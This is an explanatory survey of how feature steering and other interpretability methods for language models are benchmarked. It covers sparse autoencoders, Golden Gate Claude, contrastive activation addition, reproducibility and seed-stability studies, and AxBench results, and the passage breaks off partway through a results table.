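# Benchmarks for feature steering and other interpretability methods

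## What is feature steering, and what should a benchmark of it measure?

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering the intermediate results of its computation, while leaving the user's request and the model's trained weights unchanged. Researchers shift these results along a direction that they believe represents a concept, such as a place, a tone of voice or an error in computer code. The technique comes from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use it to check whether they have understood part of a model's internals, and also to control the model. A benchmark of steering is a shared set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing methods.

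The best-known case of feature steering is a version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put it online for 24 hours in May 2024.

### From activations to labelled features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. Steering methods usually modify the residual stream because a change made at one layer carries through to all the later ones.

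A single number in the residual stream seldom means anything by itself. Much interpretability work therefore starts from the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space. According to a related hypothesis, superposition, networks represent more concepts than their vectors have dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. If both hypotheses are right, researchers need to find these directions.

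A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train for this task. Its encoder takes an activation h and computes a number fᵢ(h), zero or greater, for each of a very large set of features. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a sum:

ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, b is a constant vector, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations. The penalty pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active per token on average. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations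 unexplained.

An SAE supplies only directions and numbers, so a person or another language model labels a feature afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active and proposing what they have in common. For one of the 34 million features, those texts were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The same feature fired on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained on text alone. It also fired weakly on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of the feature's activations fitted the label, and the strong ones fitted closely and the weak ones less so.

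### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

Once a direction is in hand, the basic steering rule is short:

h′ = h + αv

Here, h is the activation of one token at the chosen layer. The steering vector v gives the direction of the change, and researchers usually scale it to length 1. For the Golden Gate feature, v would be that feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. The strength α is a number that sets how far to push, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. The later layers receive h′ in place of h.

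Templeton and colleagues did something slightly different, called clamping. They split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error the SAE left over, set one feature in the reconstruction to a fixed value c, kept the error as it was, and passed the sum on to the next layer. They did this at every token. In the notation above, the operation comes to

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

so clamping is the same rule with a strength that varies from token to token. Suppose c is 10. On a token where the feature is silent, clamping adds 10 units of the direction, exactly as the plain rule would with α = 10. Where the text already mentions the bridge and the feature stands at 4, clamping adds only 6, while the plain rule still adds 10 and ends at 14. The difference matters most for suppression. Clamping to zero takes out exactly as much of the feature as was there, and a fixed negative α cannot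 do that, since it also pushes tokens on which the feature was never active.

### A steering vector from labelled examples

The simplest way to make a steering vector without an SAE is difference in means (DiffMean), which *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) defines as the average activation over examples that contain a concept minus the average over examples that do not.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two tokens from texts about the bridge have activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two tokens from other texts have (1, 2) and (3, 2). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is (3, 4). Dividing this vector by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). Steering a new token at (2, 1) with α = 5 adds (3, 4) and moves it to (5, 5). Its position along v rises from 2 to 7, which is between the two bridge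 examples at 6.4 and 9.2, so along v it now resembles a token from a text about the bridge. With α = 50 it would land at (32, 41), or 52 along v, far from any of the examples. Steering this strongly tends to cause degeneration, in which the output collapses into repetition or nonsense.

The two ways of finding v have different weaknesses. DiffMean requires someone to name the concept in advance and collect examples of it, and the subtraction captures every difference between the two sets of texts. If the bridge texts are all travel writing, v will also partly represent travel writing. An SAE needs no labelled examples and can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but people or models have to name its features afterwards, and those names may be wrong.

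### Why a striking demonstration is not a measurement

When the Golden Gate feature was clamped to ten times its highest observed value, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. The public version's replies were nearly as focused on the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) reports that this version would recommend spending ten dollars on the bridge toll and, if asked for a love story, would write about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. These replies clearly show that the feature was related to the bridge.

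Anthropic called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That is a fair description of the operation, since the researchers altered one feature out of millions. But Anthropic reports in the same announcement that most replies mentioned the bridge even where it was not relevant. The change therefore had a very broad effect on the model's output, and measuring how broad would take more than anecdotes.

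The demonstrations leave out other information too. Templeton and colleagues chose the Golden Gate feature and three others because they were easy to interpret, and they warn that the four are not representative. The steering strength also varied, from ten times the feature's maximum for the bridge to five for transit infrastructure and three for code errors. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. The demonstrations don't show how much ability the model had already lost at ten times the maximum, and no one counted the prompts on which steering failed.

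The paper also includes a small comparison with another method, which shows how much the set-up can affect the result. For seven cases, Templeton and colleagues built a difference-of-means vector from only one or two examples per side. In two cases these vectors steered about as well as the SAE feature, and in the other five only the feature steered usefully. But the team had chosen cases in which feature steering already worked, tuned the strength by hand and judged the outputs by eye, and they say the ranking might change with more examples. When Wu and colleagues gave the difference-of-means method (DiffMean) 72 examples per side, it did outperform SAE features on average.

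None of this undermines the original work's aim, which was to show that features have the causal effects their labels suggest. The work also states that it did not rigorously compare feature steering with other steering methods. Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) listed three questions the bridge experiments had left open: whether steering reliably changes scores on quantitative tests, whether it damages the model's other abilities, and whether anyone can predict its effects from the texts that activate a feature.

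### What a benchmark must fix, and what it should report

To answer such questions with scores, a benchmark must fix in advance the choices that someone giving a demonstration can make as they go.

A benchmark of feature steering has to specify the model, the layer, and the tokens to steer. Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the Golden Gate experiment, and benchmark builders have turned to smaller models with public weights. Templeton and colleagues worked only at the middle layer, where they expected to find the interesting abstract features, but a method that does poorly at one layer may do better at another. Anthropic steered the tokens in the user's question as well as those in the model's answer, and later noted that this may have made its results less clear.

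The choice of concepts and prompts determines how hard the test is. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) deliberately tests methods in the easiest setting. It pairs ten topics that a reader can spot in a text at once, among them coffee, chess, snow and San Francisco, with 210 open-ended prompts. It avoids ordinary questions because they can have a right answer unrelated to the concept. If the prompt asks for the value of an integral, failing to steer the reply towards unicorns would be little evidence against the method. A method that passes this test may still fail on a concept like honesty, or on a prompt that leads the model away from the concept.

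Steering strength is the most troublesome choice. The strength parameter α means different things in different methods, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that it cannot serve as a common scale. They instead compare methods by how far each one moves the activation relative to its original size. A benchmark can also let each method use its own best strength, as long as it chooses that strength by the same rule for every method.

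The next step is to grade the output. Counting mentions of the bridge is easy but misses everything else that changed. A multiple-choice test gives clear scores but covers only a narrow range of behaviour. Many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that scores each reply against a written rubric, so their results depend partly on how reliable the judge is. Bhalla and colleagues checked their judge, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, against human raters and a rule-based grammar checker.

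Finally, the benchmark needs baselines, the most important of which is prompting, or asking for the behaviour in words. When Anthropic announced Golden Gate Claude, it correctly stressed that the model had not been instructed to pretend to be a bridge, but it did not compare the results of steering with those of prompting. In Anthropic's later preliminary experiments on political questions, prompting was about as well targeted as steering.

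With these choices fixed, a benchmark should report the target effect, the side effects, and how the two trade off as steering strength varies. The target effect is how far steering produces the intended change, for instance how often the bridge appears in replies that would not otherwise have mentioned it. Side effects are unintended changes, such as broken grammar, ignored questions, lost knowledge, or shifts in some other behaviour. For example, when Anthropic increased the strength of a feature about awareness of gender bias, the model's score for age bias rose as well. Researchers define precision, the degree to which steering changes only its intended target, in several ways, so it is not always the simple reverse of side effects. The target effect and side effects both usually grow with strength, at least up to a point, so a single pair of numbers can make a method look better or worse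 depending on the strength chosen. A trade-off curve, which plots side effects against target effect as strength varies, is more informative.

Finally, a benchmark should measure how well the target effect and the side effects hold on new inputs. A steering strength that works on travel questions may have no effect on the response to a request for code, or may ruin it. At a minimum, a benchmark should choose the strength on one set of prompts and score it on another, as Wu and colleagues do by splitting their instructions in half. This guards against picking a strength that happens to suit only the tuning prompts, but both halves come from the same pool, and users may ask for very different things.

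### Testing an explanation and testing a tool

Steering is useful to interpretability researchers even when they don't want to control a model, because they have few other ways to check their work. As Templeton and colleagues point out, there is no known correct list of features to compare an SAE's against, and the quantity that training minimises is only a stand-in for what researchers want, a decomposition people can understand. Reading the texts on which a feature fires does not show whether the model uses it, since a feature could respond consistently to something without affecting what the model does next.

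Steering can also test a feature's label. If the label is right, changing the feature should change the output accordingly. The label comes from texts in which the feature is active, while steering is applied to prompts in which it is not, so the prediction could fail. Templeton and colleagues changed the code-error feature in both directions. When they raised it on a correct program, the model invented an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on a program with a misspelt variable, the model gave the output the program would have had without the mistake.

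How much such a success proves is debatable. Templeton and colleagues typically saw interesting effects only when they pushed features beyond any value they had observed on ordinary text. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, while the experimenter moves only one. That explanation is plausible, but it means the test shows how the model behaves in a state it would be unlikely to reach on its own. Failure is also ambiguous, because a label can accurately describe what activates a feature without predicting its effects. Anthropic selects features by what activates them, and later stressed that there is no inherent reason for this to match what they cause.

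Someone who wants a control tool can ignore most of this, because the vector needs no label as long as it steers the model with tolerable side effects. Bhalla and colleagues measure explanation and control separately. To test an explanation, they check whether raising a feature for "references to Paris" leads to more references to Paris. They also count a rise in the probability of the relevant words, even if it doesn't show in the finished text. To test a tool, they check whether the text stays grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt while the steering takes effect.

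Golden Gate Claude is good evidence for the feature's label, but it is a poor example of steering as a tool because it gives bad advice on how to spend ten dollars. The prompting baseline matters more for judging steering as a tool than for judging the label. A vector that steers less well than a one-line instruction is the worse tool, but an SAE feature's label may be correct even if an instruction would have changed the model's behavior more.

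## Why are steering results hard to compare and to repeat?

In 2024, there were many papers on steering methods but no sound way to choose between the methods. Research teams usually chose their own behaviours, test questions and definitions of success, and their methods generally did well on those tests. Bhalla and colleagues complained that year that the field lacked standard applications and metrics, which made it hard to tell how useful any method was in practice. When other researchers re-tested published methods under new conditions, the results were often worse. They also found that a steering vector with a good average score could push the model in the wrong direction on many prompts.

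### What evaluations lacked in 2024

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argued that an evaluation of steering should have four properties. It should test the model on open-ended text, because that is how people will use it. It should account for the probabilities the model gives to different wordings, as well as the wording it produces. Its scores should be comparable across behaviours. Finally, it should compare the steered model with the unsteered one. They concede that most existing metrics already met the last requirement, and say they list it for emphasis.

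Much of the re-testing concerned a single method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), which is difference in means applied to matched pairs. A researcher takes a multiple-choice question, appends the answer that shows the behaviour, and records the activation at that answer. The researcher then does the same with the answer that doesn't show it. The steering vector is the average difference over n questions:

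v = (1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations for the two answers to question i. Panickssery and colleagues, who developed CAA, also tested it on multiple-choice questions, but success on these does not guarantee success in conversation. Pres and colleagues used CAA to make Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, more corrigible, meaning more willing to let people modify it. They then asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose to authorise the change when given options A and B, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

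Probabilities matter because a single reply may be unrepresentative. The same team steered the model towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and had it continue a passage in which a self-described farsighted person chooses between a new car now and a better one in a year. Steering moved more than half of the probability to short-sighted words at the word that settled the choice. "Immediate" had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" added another 0.16, whereas without steering no word for the immediate option was among the ten likeliest. "Latter" also had a probability of 0.39, and the model wrote that it would prefer the "latter". Steering would seem to have failed if judged by that reply alone, but another random draw could easily have produced the opposite one.

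Turner and colleagues measured steering towards weddings by counting occurrences of nine words, such as "bride" and "honeymoon". Nobody could write such a list for truthfulness, so scores for weddings and truthfulness have no common scale.

Pres and colleagues evaluate steering using a chat prompt and two prewritten continuations, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. They run the model with and without steering and record the log-likelihood of each continuation, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce exactly that text. They rescale these values so that different behaviours can be compared, then measure how much steering raises the values for wanted continuations and lowers those for unwanted ones. They keep the two measurements separate because some uses, such as reducing toxic language, depend mostly on making unwanted text less likely. They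 also compute both on the hardest quarter, half and three quarters of the samples, where the unsteered model most favours the unwanted continuation, because a model that already prefers truthful answers, for example, has little room to improve on the easy samples.

They applied this test to CAA and to inference-time intervention (ITI). Attention heads move information between tokens, and ITI shifts the outputs of selected heads along a direction associated with truthfulness. On the hardest quarter, ITI raised the truthful continuations by 0.08 on the rescaled measure and lowered the false ones by the same amount. CAA's results were less consistent. Steering away from hallucination lowered the false continuations by 0.07 on the hardest half but raised the truthful ones by only 0.02. For corrigibility on the hardest quarter, the unwanted continuations fell by 0.04, but the wanted ones also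 fell slightly. The myopia vector also made both kinds less likely. The team concluded that CAA performs worse than earlier reports had suggested.

The pipeline only approximates open-ended generation, because GPT-4 wrote the continuations and Llama might never write anything like them. The common scale depends on two extreme samples in each dataset, the most likely unwanted continuation and the least likely wanted one. The team used only 50 prompts and reported differences of a few hundredths without margins of error, so the ranking of the CAA vectors is not very reliable. The gap between the multiple-choice and open-ended replies is the more worrying finding, because it casts doubt on the format researchers had used to collect most of the favourable evidence.

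### The case for shared benchmarks

In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (November 2024), Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues concluded that researchers mostly trained and evaluated each steering method on datasets made for it, and often left out the datasets of earlier papers. Their post gives the example of a comparison between in-context vectors and function vectors. Function vectors did well on tasks that turn an input into a definite output, such as translation, but steered away from the goal on a task about changing the sentiment of a text. In-context vectors were better at shifting high-level behaviour but did poorly on the translation-like tasks. Each method had succeeded in the paper that introduced it, and its weaknesses became clear only when both were tested on the same tasks.

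Braun and colleagues therefore called for common benchmarks with clearly defined test sets and metrics. They also wanted more realistic tests, such as multi-turn conversations, and asked researchers to look for and publish cases where their methods fail. They criticised the field for ignoring the damage steering does to a model's general performance or measuring it in ways that understate it.

The critics were a fairly small circle of researchers whose work overlapped. The post summarises work from two research groups, at Cambridge and University College London, and several of its authors also worked on the studies it cites, so those studies are less independent of one another than the citations make them look. But Bhalla and colleagues, who were outside that circle, had much the same complaint about metrics. AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in 2025, is a shared benchmark of the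 kind these critics wanted.

### How a good average can hide reversed cases

A common test makes averages comparable, but an average can still mislead. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at how CAA affected individual prompts. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as corrigibility and short-sightedness, most of them written by a language model, and two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For each question they computed

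m = logit(wanted answer) − logit(unwanted answer)

A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The measure m is the logit of the wanted answer minus that of the unwanted one, so adding 1 to m multiplies the odds of the wanted answer over the unwanted one by about 2.7. The team measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the line's slope the prompt's steerability. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model towards the opposite of the intended answer.

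An average can conceal large differences between prompts. In an invented example, vector A raises m by 1.4 on each of ten prompts, while vector B raises it by 3 on six prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other four. Both average 1.4, so they would look equal in a table of averages. If the model starts out undecided on every prompt, vector A raises the probability of the wanted answer from 50% to about 80% each time. Vector B raises it to 95% on six prompts and lowers it to 27% on the other four. If the wanted answer is the honest one, vector B makes the model less honest on those four prompts.

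Tan and colleagues found that many real vectors resemble vector B. Steerability varied widely across prompts for every behaviour they evaluated, and it was negative for some prompts. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs.

If steering has the reverse effect on about half of the prompts, the vector may have nothing to do with the behaviour, since an unrelated vector would probably push about half of the prompts each way. On some datasets, though, the prompts fell into two separate clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. An unrelated vector would not normally produce that pattern, which suggests that the vector had a systematic effect on something other than the behaviour.

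Some of that effect came from the layout of the questions. The team had shuffled the answers so that the wanted one was equally often A or B and, where relevant, equally often Yes or No. Any preference for a letter should then have averaged out. But the vectors still worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter, which was B for a corrigibility dataset and A for one about self-awareness. These biases accounted for a large part of the variation on some datasets, while on others most of it remained unexplained.

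The choice of dataset also strongly affected the scores. The team ranked the datasets by steerability for Llama and for Qwen, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order. The rankings were this similar even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. Two papers that test the same method on different behaviours can therefore report very different results, even if neither contains a mistake.

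The format of the test can matter as much. Tan and colleagues list a corrigibility dataset among those with high median steerability, but Pres and colleagues found that CAA did not make corrigible continuations more likely. Both teams steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13. Steering strength and other details differed, but the most obvious difference is that Tan's team used multiple-choice questions and Pres's team used longer replies.

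Vectors held up better when the surrounding instructions changed. The London team built vectors under a neutral prompt, then applied them where a user or system message encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly still worked best on the same datasets, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but it was weaker on average. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This correlation was weak, but if it is real it is a problem, because people mostly want steering for behaviour that a model would not otherwise show.

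### What predicts whether a vector will be reliable

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested whether better training prompts would fix the problem. They applied CAA to Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets, using 250 training and 500 test samples for each. They varied whether the training prompts included an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Seven of the eight combinations are usable, because without any of these elements the two sides of a pair would be identical.

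All seven prompt types moved m in the right direction on average, and none was clearly best. Steering moved m in the wrong direction for about a third of all samples, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the same experiments, Braun (2025) found that between 29% and 43% of samples went the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. On the six most steerable datasets, the average shift in m was between 2.12 and 3.15, enough to multiply the odds of the wanted answer by roughly 8 to 23, but between 9.5% and 22.5% of samples still went the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, about half went the wrong way, and the average shift was negative for some prompt types.

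These percentages measure something slightly different from those of Tan and colleagues. Braun and colleagues count a sample as reversed if m falls when they steer at a strength of 1, whereas Tan and colleagues use the slope of a line fitted over all seven strengths. If negative strengths suppress a behaviour well on some prompt, but a strength of 1 makes the behaviour very slightly less likely, the fitted line can still slope upwards. The prompt would then count as steerable for Tan and colleagues but reversed for Braun and colleagues. Both counts also treat a tiny reversal the same as a large one.

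The seven prompt types produced different vectors from the same samples. Cosine similarity between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. Braun nonetheless found that datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, with many correlations above 0.8. Correlations were much weaker for individual samples, and some were negative. Two laboratories using different training prompts might therefore agree that a behaviour is steerable but disagree about the prompts on which steering fails.

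The geometry of the training activations did predict reliability. Each training pair gives a difference δᵢ = aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. v represents them well if they all point in roughly the same direction, but they partly cancel if they don't. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3), each of length 5, average to (3.5, 3.5), which has a length of 4.95. But (3, 4) and (3, −4), also of length 5, average to (3, 0), which has a length of 3 and describes neither pair well. In Braun's data, the typical difference was about twice as long as v on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones. Datasets whose differences had a higher cosine similarity to v showed larger effects and fewer reversed samples.

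Braun also measured how well the steering direction separates the two groups of activations. Project every activation onto the line through the two group averages, and compute

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ⁺² + σ⁻²)/2)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group along the line. A large d′ means that the groups barely overlap. It too went with larger effects and fewer reversals. Both measures need only the training activations, so a researcher can compute them before steering anything.

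Part of the link between these predictors and effect size may be mechanical. Braun steered with v at its natural length, so where the differences cancel, v is short and a strength of 1 changes the activations less. That alone would not explain why more samples go the wrong way, so the link is probably not entirely mechanical. The thesis also shows that adding instructions and worked examples makes the training differences agree much more, but the resulting vectors steer no more reliably. Agreement seems to predict which behaviours will steer well under a given kind of training prompt, but it is a poor guide to which kind of training prompt to use.

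The number of training examples also affects how repeatable the results are. With 5 to 30 randomly chosen samples, vectors for the same behaviour and prompt type varied so much that Braun and colleagues could not distinguish the prompt types at all. With 200 to 500 samples, repeated draws gave almost identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99. According to the thesis, about 150 samples are enough for most datasets to reach a cosine similarity of 0.95 with a vector built from 500. This similarity is somewhat inflated because the 150 samples were among the 500. The comparison by Templeton and colleagues used only one or two examples per side, which made it especially sensitive to which examples were chosen.

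All of these reversal rates come from multiple-choice questions, the format that Pres and colleagues found misleading, and from two models that are small and old by current standards. The rates for longer replies from larger models could be higher or lower.

### How much an SAE changes with its random seed

A CAA vector is fixed once the model, the layer and the examples are fixed. The features an SAE learns could also depend on the random seed, a number that determines the SAE's starting weights, because training can produce many different solutions.

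In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs of about 33,000 features each on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. Because an SAE's features come in no particular order, Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair them one to one and make the pairs as similar as possible, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger SAE, with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

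Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the other SAE might never have found this feature.

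*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), by contrast, had found that training runs were robust to a change of seed at each of three layers. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work reporting more than 90% agreement on GPT-2 used smaller SAEs and a different design. In their own experiments, smaller SAEs also agreed more than larger ones, and the older SAEs that penalise total activation agreed more than the newer TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features on each token.

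*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether SAE features reappear across training runs. It trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. On average, a feature in one SAE had a similar feature in about 75% of the other 95. Around half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in almost none. The older SAE design had 81% stable features and fewer than 1% unstable ones at a similar sparsity, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Training the TopK SAEs on more data reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, where it levelled off.

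The 75% and 42% figures measure different things. The two teams studied different models and different parts of the network, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder vectors, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match. The looser rule is arguably more relevant to steering, since researchers add the decoder vector to the activations.

The features that fail to recur also seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for unstable features firing less often. Even so, this harmed the SAE's reconstructions and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did. The unstable features also tended to lie in a region of activation space that stayed much the same from run to run, but different SAEs seem to divide that region along different axes. This implies that other researchers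 have a fair chance of finding a paper's steering direction in their own SAE only if the paper used a stable feature.

A convincing label does not show that a feature will recur across seeds. The same team trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic labels for the SAEs' features could still score highly, but few of the features recurred across seeds.

Two SAEs can score about equally well on benchmarks while having few individual features in common. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, but reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 5 million. Tests that intervene on features, for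 example to change one attribute of a text and leave others alone, showed no consistent gain from more data.

### What a paper has to report

Each of these sources of variation reflects a choice that authors can report. The table lists the settings another team would need to repeat a steering result.

| Setting | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and chat formatting | Prompt format alone changed the corrigibility result in the test by Pres and colleagues |
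| Layer | Layer number, and whether the change is to the residual stream or another component | CAA changes the residual stream, ITI the outputs of attention heads |
| Token positions | Prompt, reply, every token or only the last | Tan and colleagues steered the last token, Templeton and colleagues every token |
| Vector scaling | Natural length or a fixed length | Disagreement between training pairs shortens a raw vector |
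| Strength | The value, its units, and the prompts used to choose it | The same number can mean a different push for each method |
| Decoding | Likeliest token or random sampling, with the temperature and number of samples | The myopia example could have gone either way |
| Judge | Model, exact version and full rubric | A different judge may grade the same reply differently |
| Data | Training and test examples, how many, and the prompt template | With few examples, chance largely determines the vector |
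| Seeds | Those for SAE training, choice of examples and text generation | Different seeds can give different features, vectors and replies |

Leaving out even one of these details can mislead other researchers. For example, one group successfully matched features between SAEs on adjacent layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose then learned, in personal communication with the DeepMind interpretability team, that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. They think the successful matching probably depended on the shared seed.

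Even when a steering experiment is fully reported, outsiders cannot repeat it without the materials. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, is proprietary, and an ordinary text interface doesn't expose its activations. The pipeline of Pres and colleagues also needs the log-likelihoods of whole continuations. Outsiders can read the published examples but cannot try other prompts, add a baseline or count the reversed cases.

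Steering results are hard to repeat when the SAE is unreleased, even if the model is public. Suppose Anthropic published the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet but kept its SAEs private. Other researchers could train their own, at considerable expense, and look for a Golden Gate Bridge feature. If they found none, they could not tell whether the original feature was a quirk of one training run or whether their own run had missed it. Releasing the trained SAE removes this ambiguity because everyone can then steer with the same direction.

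Scores also become impossible to reproduce if a company updates or withdraws the model that judged the replies, even if the researchers recorded its version. Researchers can guard against this by publishing the steered replies, so that others can grade them with a different judge.

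## How does AxBench compare steering methods, and what did it find?

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares prompting, fine-tuning and interpretability methods in two tests. In the steering test, a method must make a model's replies include a given concept. In the detection test, it must recognise which texts contain the concept. Prompting won the steering test by a wide margin, and SAE features did poorly on both tests. Since then, several new methods have matched or beaten prompting on some of the models.

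### The concepts and the training texts

The concepts are the labels of SAE features. Wu and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written labels for the SAEs in Gemma Scope. They used 500 labels for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the larger Gemma-2-9B. Typical labels are "terms related to online gambling and casinos" and "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects", both listed in a follow-up from the same group, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

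This choice of concepts should favour SAEs, because every concept on the list has an SAE feature that supposedly represents it. The SAE method steers with that feature's direction, while the other interpretability methods have to find a direction from examples.

Each concept has 144 training examples, 72 that contain it and 72 that do not. For the first half, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini classifies the concept as ordinary text, code or mathematics, then answers instructions of that kind while including the concept in its replies. For the second half, the Gemma model that the researchers plan to steer answers instructions of all kinds as it normally would. All the concepts share one set of these ordinary replies, which keeps costs low. The code that Wu and colleagues published can generate data for a new concept for less than a cent.

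The detection test also includes hard negatives, which are texts that seem to contain the concept but do not. GPT-4o mini lists words related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes texts that use them in another sense. For the gambling concept, a hard negative might be a text about computer chips. A method that only detects the word "chip" would wrongly flag it.

### From three grades to one score

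The steering test uses ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public collection of requests for testing chat models. The instructions are unrelated to the concept. The steered model answers each one at 14 strengths, from 0.2 to 5 times the highest activation recorded for the direction. Replies stop after 128 tokens. GPT-4o mini then grades each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three points: whether it contains the concept, relates to the instruction, and is fluent.

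Five of the ten instructions serve to choose the strength, separately for each concept. The reported score comes from the other five, at that strength only. The score of a single reply is the harmonic mean of its grades for concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f):

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. Grades of 2, 2 and 0 give a score of 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. Any zero grade makes the whole score 0, so a method cannot make up for ignoring the question by mentioning the concept more often.

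The rule rewards balance, but it gives very different failures the same score. A reply scores 0 if steering has no effect, because it gets 0 for the concept. It also scores 0 if steering turns it into fluent text about casinos that ignores the question, because it gets 0 for the instruction. Readers therefore cannot tell from a low average whether a vector was too weak, too strong or pointing in the wrong direction.

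Because the grades are whole numbers, every reply scores either 0 or at least 1. The average score can therefore be used to estimate how many replies passed, meaning that none of their grades was zero. If a share p of replies pass, the average must lie between p and 2p. SAE features averaged 0.165, so between 8% and 17% of their replies passed. Prompting averaged 0.894, so between 45% and 89% passed.

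The instruction grade depends on whether the reply is on topic, so a wrong or useless answer can still get a high grade. Golden Gate Claude's advice about the bridge toll would probably earn full marks. AxBench would also not detect that steering had made a model worse at arithmetic, as long as the model's replies still looked like attempts at the problem.

### What the two tests found

The table gives each method's average over the four layers. Steering scores run from 0 to 2. Detection scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

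| Method | How it works | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction to include the concept; for detection, a language model's verdict | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trained changes to the activations of the prompt, at several layers | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | Retraining all the weights (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | Training small matrices that modify the weights | 0.615 | – |
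| ReFT-r1 | One trained direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| DiffMean | Difference between the average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
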